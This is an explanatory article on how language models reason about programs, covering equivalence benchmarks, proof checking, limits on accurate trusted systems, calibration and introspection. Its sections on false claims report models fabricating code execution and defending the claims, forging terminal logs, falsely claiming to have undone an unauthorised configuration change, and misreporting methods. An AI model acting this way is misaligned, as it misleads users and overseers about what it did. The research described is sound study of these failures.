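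The researchers also warn that their programs are small and that in real software, loops that stop outnumber endless ones by hundreds or thousands to one. Suppose a model correctly classifies 94% of each kind of loop, and one loop in 1,000 runs forever. The model will raise about 64 false alarms for each endless loop it correctly reports.

### Seeing that two programs share a table

To tell that two programs are equivalent, a model must recognise that two different rules have the same table, as the loop and the formula for adding the numbers from 1 to n do. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, judging 78.0% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

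Pairs that differed only in variable names were the easiest, and the best model got 91.5% of them right. The hardest category was programs for graphics processors that a compiler had rearranged to run faster, where the best score was 62.3%. Models tended to label programs that looked very different as not equivalent. In this category, o3-mini correctly labelled 90.5% of the non-equivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones.

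o3-mini could also miss a small change that made two programs differ. It correctly judged that two versions of a matrix calculation were equivalent. The researchers then removed an instruction that made parallel parts of one version wait for each other. Without it, one part could read data before another had finished writing it. o3-mini still answered "equivalent", but it recognised the error when the researchers hinted at what they had removed.

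EquiBench uses several standards of equivalence, much as Church said there were several notions of function in intension. Two graphics programs are equivalent if their outputs match apart from rounding. The standard is stricter for C programs from which a compiler had removed unused code, because their variables must also match at every corresponding point of the run. Two programs could therefore give the same output for every input and still fail the stricter test.

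The right answers are also hard to know. *Auto-SPT* (2025) notes that a common way to judge equivalence is to compare outputs on a set of test inputs. For programs from coding contests, EquiBench counts two solutions as equivalent if the contest accepted both, so a rare error that the contest's tests missed would make the label wrong.

The same problem affects a newer test that pairs human-written contest solutions in C++, Java and Python. Sun, Gheyi and Assunção (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, found that OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 80–85% of equivalent pairs and 83–93% of non-equivalent pairs, depending on the languages. Some small models hardly compared the programs. Mistral 7B, for example, answered "equivalent" almost every time, so it was right on nearly all equivalent pairs but only 1–3% of non-equivalent ones.

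o4-mini was more likely to answer "equivalent" when the code looked similar, whether or not this was correct. Harder problems made it worse in both directions. From the easiest level to the hardest, its "equivalent" answers fell from 83% to 54% on equivalent pairs and rose from 6% to 33% on the others. In a further test with 900 pairs, it changed its answer between three identical runs on 18% of them.

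Sun and colleagues examined 81 pairs that o4-mini had repeatedly got wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash also failed on 24 of these. Asking o4-mini to reason step by step corrected nine of the 81, and in 17 of the remaining 72 the problem was the label rather than the model's answer. The researchers attribute the other 55 failures to missing knowledge or to faulty reasoning, such as reaching a conclusion too early.

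### Proofs that two programs agree

The strongest recent models can often prove that two programs agree. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) gave five models 200 pairs of short programs in two invented languages. One replaces "+" and other operators with unfamiliar symbols. The other also reverses conditions, so a loop continues while its condition is false.

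The models first gave a verdict with an explanation in ordinary language. In a separate task, they had to write a proof that divided the two programs into matching parts and stated how their variables relate before and after each part. A checker tested each claim and whether the claims fit together. A model could leave a part as an assumption, which an automatic solver then tried to confirm.

| Model | Correct verdicts | Proofs accepted at the first attempt | Share of program statements left to the solver in these proofs |
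|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 94% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 54.5% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 53% | 77% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 40.5% | 94% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 97% | 40% | 94% |

The verdicts are weak evidence because all 200 pairs are equivalent, so a model that always answered "equivalent" would be right every time. The proofs are a better test, though success also depends on writing them in the correct format. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 58 malformed proofs at its first attempt. After feedback from the checker, the model's acceptance rate rose to 97.5%, and the rate across all five models rose from 56.4% to about 80%.

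In one case, Opus correctly judged two programs equivalent but gave a wrong argument. Both programs draw a row of an image one pixel at a time. One resets x and y to zero after each pixel except the last, while the other resets them when the next pixel begins. Opus claimed that x and y always match between pixels, but in one run, x is 0 in the first program and 5 in the second at that point. When it had to write a checkable proof, Opus gave the correct relation for each stage after further attempts.

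Qwen3.8 27B correctly predicted the outputs of both programs for 93.5% of the pairs, on one input each, but produced the fewest accepted proofs. GLM-5.3 predicted both outputs for 63.5% of the pairs but produced more accepted proofs. Predicting what two programs output is therefore a different ability from proving that they agree.

An accepted proof may also establish less than it seems to, because the solver follows a loop for only a limited number of rounds. GPT-6 Luna and Qwen usually left whole loops to the solver, so their proofs did not show that the programs agree beyond that limit. GPT-6.1 Sol more often supplied a relation that every round preserves, which is the kind of argument that covers loops of any length.

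### Systems that may abstain but must not err

A system could avoid mistakes by answering only when it is certain. But *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025), presented at the FORC conference in 2026, proves that no system can be accurate, be trusted and have human-level reasoning all at once. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

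One version of the proof concerns a time limit. Let A be an accurate system that always gives the same answer to the same question. A programmer writes a program S that works as follows:

1. Use A to find out whether S itself stops within a billion steps.
2. If A answers "no", stop at once.
3. Otherwise, run forever.

If A answered "no" with time to spare, S would stop within the billion steps, and A would be wrong. If A answered "yes", S would run forever, and A would again be wrong. So A has to answer "don't know" unless it uses nearly the whole billion steps. But someone who trusts A to be accurate can prove in a few lines that S doesn't stop within a billion steps. S stops only if A answers "no", and an accurate A answers "no" only if S doesn't stop within that limit.

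Panigrahy and Sharan use a related construction to remove the time limit. For any accurate system, there is a program that always stops but that the system can never classify as stopping. They extend the result to other semantic properties, such as whether a program ever does something harmful, for systems that always stop and meet some further conditions. Systems that give probabilities have the same problem. If such a system always stops, and its estimate of the probability that a program will stop is never off by more than 25 percentage points, it must still abstain on some program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99%.

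The person's advantage is smaller than it seems. A could also prove that if A is accurate, S doesn't stop within the limit. The person can conclude outright that S doesn't stop within the limit only by assuming that A is accurate, and if that assumption is wrong, her proof fails. Developers could also build a new system that gives the right answer about S, but a programmer could then write another program that defeats the new system in the same way.

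Panigrahy and Sharan stress that these are worst cases and that an accurate system may still solve a vast number of problems. The theorem means that when such a system answers "don't know" about a program that has not been run, someone else may have a short proof of what the program does. This limit does not apply to GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, because they are not accurate in this strict sense. Either could answer "no" about its own version of S, and the program would then stop, making the answer wrong.

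## What do models say about outputs they have not computed?

An accurate system, in Panigrahy and Sharan's strict sense, must sometimes answer "don't know". Chatbots can give that answer too, but most did not in an informal test published on a Taiwanese university's website. On February 24, 2025, 張, in *Large Language Models Cannot Tame Pi*, asked eight chatbots where the digits 1026 appear in pi. Claude gave no position, and the other seven each gave a different one, including 6,284 from GPT, 1,639 from Grok and 39 from Qwen2.5-Max. According to the search site Pi-Search, the string first appears at position 14,678.

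Five of the seven answers are lower than 14,678, so they must be wrong. The other two, 175,319 and 176,451, could be later appearances only by luck, because the string appears about once in every 10,000 positions.

張 also asked the chatbots which four digits were at the positions they had named. Six gave digits, but none gave 1026. Qwen answered 7169, which is correct for position 39, so it could produce digits showing that its first answer was wrong. Le Chat answered 3141 for position 176,451, which may have been another guess, since those are the first four digits of pi. 張 thinks the chatbots went wrong because they wrote programs that failed to run properly, but the article doesn't show any. When 張 pointed out that an online tool could find the answer, GPT and Grok used it and got the right position.

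### Honest replies and misleading ones

Suppose someone asks a language model for the millionth decimal digit of pi, which it has neither computed nor memorised. The table gives three honest replies, then two misleading ones.

| Reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Give the rule | "Compute pi to a million decimal places and take the last digit." |
| Give a probability | "I haven't worked it out, so I'd give each digit about 10%." |
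| Offer to compute it | "I can run a short program to find it." |
| Present a guess as a result | "The digit is 4." |
| Claim a computation that never happened | "I ran a program, and the digit is 4." |

An offer to compute an output is honest only if the model can carry it out, so a model without a code tool should give the user a program to run instead. A probability can be more useful when the question is where the string 1026 appears in pi than when it is about a single digit. If the digits of pi behave like random ones, a given four-digit string has about an even chance of appearing within the first 7,000 positions and a 95% chance of appearing within the first 30,000.

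"The digit is 4" is a good reply from a model that has computed or memorised the digit. If the model is guessing, the reply is misleading, because the user will probably take it for a result. If the model also says "I ran a program" when it didn't, that claim about what it did is false even if the digit is 4.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates accuracy, which is whether a model's beliefs match the facts, from honesty, which is whether its statements match its beliefs. It argues that developers often mistake tests of accuracy for tests of honesty. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, makes a related distinction between factual hallucinations, such as giving a wrong date, and situational hallucinations, such as behaving as though a missing tool were connected.

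Anthropic screened 886 everyday coding sessions with a near-final version of Mythos 5 and found that the most frequent problem was stating unverified guesses as fact, which happened 41 times. A separate test used coding questions that looked easy but required the model to follow function calls through several files. A model could go wrong by guessing what a variable did, much as a reader could by trusting the name of the remove_evens function. Mythos 5 missed only one question.

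Some requests have no correct output, such as a request for a program that solves the halting problem. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 open-weight models on impossible programming requests. The models made something up in 54% of cases, two-thirds of the time without any caveat, and correctly refused in 31%. Larger models were better at spotting algorithmic impossibilities and conflicting requirements. On these requests, the smallest models made something up 84% of the time and the largest 32%. But larger models were no better at recognizing which software packages exist, so the paper recommends checking package names against a registry.

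### False claims of having run something

In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce described tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model had no tools, so it could not run code, but it often claimed to have done so. In one conversation, a tester asked for a random 512-bit prime. The model gave a number and claimed to have checked it with a program, but the number was not prime. Only about one in 355 numbers of that size is prime, so an untested guess will almost always be wrong. When the tester pointed out the error, the model blamed a copying mistake. Transluce concluded that o3 "frequently fabricates actions it took to fulfill user requests" and defends the fabrications when users challenge them.

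Halstead and Westover found similar behaviour in the smaller o3-mini. Their prompt asked for the result of a program and insisted that the model carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They say that the model's written reasoning often shows deliberate deception in response to difficult requests like this. When a model doesn't write out its reasoning, it can be unclear whether a false claim comes from confusion, a wish to please the user, or deception.

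Chatbots were inventing the results of actions before reasoning models existed. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) examined 11,429 conversations about Python from 2023 and 2024 with a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and had no tools. In 450 of them, users seemed to expect something the chatbot could not do, such as run code or open a web page. It explicitly refused in only a minority of these conversations. In others it answered with qualifications or pretended to comply. Among the most common types of request, it refused least often where pretending was easiest. A program's output is text, so a model can always write something that looks like it.

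The Mythos 5 system card reports a test with 500 prompts that asked models to run code, read a file, use a command line or query a database. The models had no tools and were not told that they had any. A model failed if it invented output and led the user to believe that the output came from a tool. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided this on 95% of prompts, Opus 4.7 on 89%, Mythos 5 on 87% and the earlier Mythos Preview on 85%. The failure rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Anthropic built the set from prompts on which an older model, Opus 4.6, had invented results.

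OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test for coding tasks. OpenAI counted false reports of completed actions, tool access, checks and ongoing background work. With both models at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading reports four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the models were given a task that normally required a web search, but the search tool was unavailable. Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and removed the standard instructions that its own products use to discourage it. Like Anthropic's 500 prompts, these tests can compare models but do not measure how often users encounter false claims.

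Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a measurement that covers a wider range of work, though from training rather than customer use. On a shared set of tasks, an automatic classifier flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1 for contradictions between the model's final report and what it had done. The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

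Agents that have tools also make false claims. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) labelled 86 items as unsupported claims that an agent had done or investigated something, and 53 as forged evidence, such as fake terminal logs. In one case, an agent repeatedly claimed to have reversed an unauthorised configuration change when it had not.

The surest way to check a model's claim that it ran code is to use an execution record that the model doesn't write. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science. Each model had to write a function, and the researchers ran it to get the answer instead of taking the answer from the model's text. In another version, the models answered directly. Across these runs, the researchers confirmed ten cases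 in which a model claimed to have run code that it hadn't run, eight from ClimateGPT models and two from Qwen3.6 27B. They found none in leading models, but they searched the responses for telltale words and could have missed cases that were worded differently.

Leading models sometimes misreported which rule they had used. One problem asked how a plume of pollution spreads on an overcast night and required the Turner coefficients. GPT-5.5 used the Briggs coefficients but said it had used Turner's. The code did run, so a log showing only that it had run would not reveal the error. The researchers found it by comparing the formulas in the code with the model's description. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly misdescribed how it did addition, but researchers had to trace the computation inside the network to find out.

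### Why models answer anyway

One likely cause is a scoring rule that gives no credit for saying "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model that guesses a digit of pi earns 0.1 points on average, and a model that says it doesn't know earns none, so training on this score favours guessing. If a wrong answer loses a point instead, guessing the digit loses 0.8 points on average, and guessing scores better than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

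Transluce suggested that training that rewards correct final answers might explain some of o3's behaviour. A grader that sees only the answer cannot check whether the model ran the program it mentions. Mythos 5's results fit this explanation. Anthropic found that the model was more inclined than Opus 4.8 to attempt an answer, so it answered more factual questions correctly but also invented more results when a tool or file it needed was missing. This is only a correlation in a few models, since Anthropic did not vary the scoring rule.

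Training on human approval may add to the problem. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier findings that such training makes responses more convincing but not more correct, and that assistants tend to go along with what users seem to believe. Someone who asks a chatbot to run a program evidently believes that it can, so the chatbot may go along with that belief.

Another of Transluce's explanations is that OpenAI's reasoning models did not keep their written reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. If a user asked o3 how it had found a number, the model could see the number but not the reasoning behind it. It had to reconstruct what it had done, and may have said it ran a program because that was a plausible way to get such a number. This could explain why the model defended its false claims, but not why it made the first one.

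Halstead and Westover suggest that the behaviour might follow predictably from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written policies before they answer. They also list alternative explanations and experiments that could distinguish between them.

Training models to reason doesn't seem to make false claims unavoidable. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.8 are both reasoning models, and both made fewer such claims than the models their developers compared them with. But the developers changed many things between models, so we can't tell from these comparisons which change helped.

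### Confidence in a calculation

A model that gives a probability instead of an answer can still mislead if the probability is badly wrong, so researchers check its calibration, which can differ between facts and calculations. If a model without tools can't recall the year of a battle, reasoning for longer will rarely help. But if it can't recall the product of two numbers, it can still calculate the answer, so its confidence should depend on how well it calculates and whether it has done the calculation yet.

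In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans finetuned GPT-3 to follow each answer to an arithmetic question with a confidence level. The training target was the share of questions of the same type that GPT-3 got right, so the model was learning how hard each type of question was for it. They trained it on addition and subtraction, then tested it on other questions, including multiplication and division, and it remained moderately well calibrated.

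In the same year, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic compared two kinds of self-assessment. In one, a model proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true. In the other, the model estimated whether it could answer correctly before it proposed anything. The second kind carried over only partly from trivia questions to other tasks, such as arithmetic and programming, and was less well calibrated there. A model that is well calibrated on facts may therefore be poorly calibrated on calculations.

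*CALIBER* (2026) explains why confidence before reasoning needs a different training target from confidence after answering. Suppose a model solves a problem in seven of ten attempts. Before it has computed an answer, the best estimate of its chance of success is 70%. After an attempt, its confidence should be close to 100% if that answer is right and close to 0% if it is wrong, to the extent that the model can tell which.

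Even that estimate differs from a probability for the output itself. A model with a code tool may assign a 99% probability to being able to find the millionth digit of pi, but only 10% to each of the ten possible values.

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can get a perfect score by always stating its overall accuracy. Such a model would be equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

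For example, suppose two models each get 60 of 100 calculations right. One always states 60%, so its calibration error is zero. The other states 90% for every right answer and 10% for every wrong one, so its calibration error is 10 percentage points. The second model is much more useful, because a user can tell which answers to check. It also has the better Brier score, 0.01 compared with 0.24 for the first model. The Brier score here is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong).

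*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) measured accuracy and calibration error on competition mathematics. The table shows its results for Llama 3.1 8B before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 36.3% | 48.1 points | 35.1 points |
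| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 5.0% | 71.0 points | 73.1 points |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 4.4% | 64.5 points | 58.2 points |
| AMC 2023 | 8.9% | 13.3% | 63.5 points | 59.3 points |
| AMC 2024 | 7.8% | 11.5% | 67.0 points | 49.2 points |

Before the extra training, the model got every AIME 2025 problem wrong, yet its average confidence was 64.5%. This figure is its calibration error, which equals average confidence when every answer is wrong.

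*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes models trained with rewards for checkable answers as systematically overconfident. Llama 3.1 8B was already overconfident before this training, which reduced its calibration error on four of the five tests. The error stayed very large because the model was still wrong most of the time and its confidence did not fall nearly far enough. Figures for such a small model don't show how well calibrated the leading models of late 2026 are.

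Training a model to state better probabilities has also proved difficult. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* found that even after training aimed at calibration, stated confidences cluster at a few values, and right and wrong answers share those values. It attributes part of the problem to having the model write its confidence as text, because training can then only reward or penalise the number the model wrote and cannot directly adjust the calculation behind it. The paper's alternative, CREDO, reads the confidence from the network in a form that training can adjust directly. It had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods tested on mathematics and code.

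A model's stated confidence can still be informative when it is badly calibrated. *DirEAG* (2026) uses it as evidence when choosing between answers to arithmetic word problems, then adjusts the final score to better match the probability that the answer is correct. This improved calibration on three sets of problems. The tests used medium-sized open-weight models, partly because the strongest models may make too few mistakes on standard arithmetic to show whether their confidence falls when they are wrong.

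### When the function is the model itself

A model that gives itself a 70% chance of solving a problem is predicting its own behaviour. Felix Binder and colleagues studied a simpler kind of self-prediction in *Looking Inward* (2024) by asking models about the answers they would give to prompts they had not yet received. The function here is the model itself, which takes a prompt and returns an answer.

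For example, researchers might ask a model, "If someone asked you to name an animal, what would the second letter of your answer be?" The model must reply without first writing down the name of an animal. If it would answer "elephant", the correct reply is "l". The researchers can then check the reply by asking the model to name an animal.

A model might predict its own behaviour well just by learning from examples what language models usually say. To test for that, Binder and colleagues finetuned one model to predict its own behaviour and finetuned a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from the same examples. If the examples were all a model needed, the second model should have done just as well. But Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model overall, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time.

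In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour with further finetuning. The model's predictions tended to follow its new behaviour, although it had been trained to predict the old one. The researchers concluded that models can learn things about themselves that are not in their training data, and called this introspection.

They suggest that a model does this by self-simulation. In the example, it would work out internally that it would say "elephant" and then extract the second letter. If so, the model does compute the output before it answers the question but doesn't write it down. They did not test this mechanism, and proposed that future work look for it inside open-weight models.

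Self-simulation would also explain why the ability is limited. A model that must reply immediately cannot first run all the forward passes that a long answer takes. Binder and colleagues found introspection only on simple tasks. They saw no clear evidence of it in GPT-3.5, perhaps because that model was too weak to combine the necessary steps. Training in self-prediction also didn't improve performance on other tasks related to self-knowledge. They acknowledge that the self-prediction tasks have no practical use, since anyone who wants to know what a model would answer can give it the prompt.

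No model can predict itself correctly on every question, because a question can refer to the model's own answer. If the question is "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?", both "yes" and "no" are wrong. Turing's proof about halting uses the same kind of self-reference.

The word "introspection" may suggest more than the experiments show. A model that reads a question about naming an animal may begin to favour "elephant", just as it would if asked to name one. Another model might favour "tiger" and so predict the first model's answer less well. The first model would then have an advantage because the same habits shape both its prediction and its answer, even without any further knowledge of itself.

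Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald (2025) found no such advantage in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They tested 21 open-weight models on grammar and next-word prediction, comparing each model's answers to questions about language with the probabilities it assigned to the words or sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. Binder and colleagues had trained their models to predict themselves, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Song and colleagues' result suggests that models don't necessarily have this ability without such training, and that a fair test should compare a model with one that behaves almost identically.
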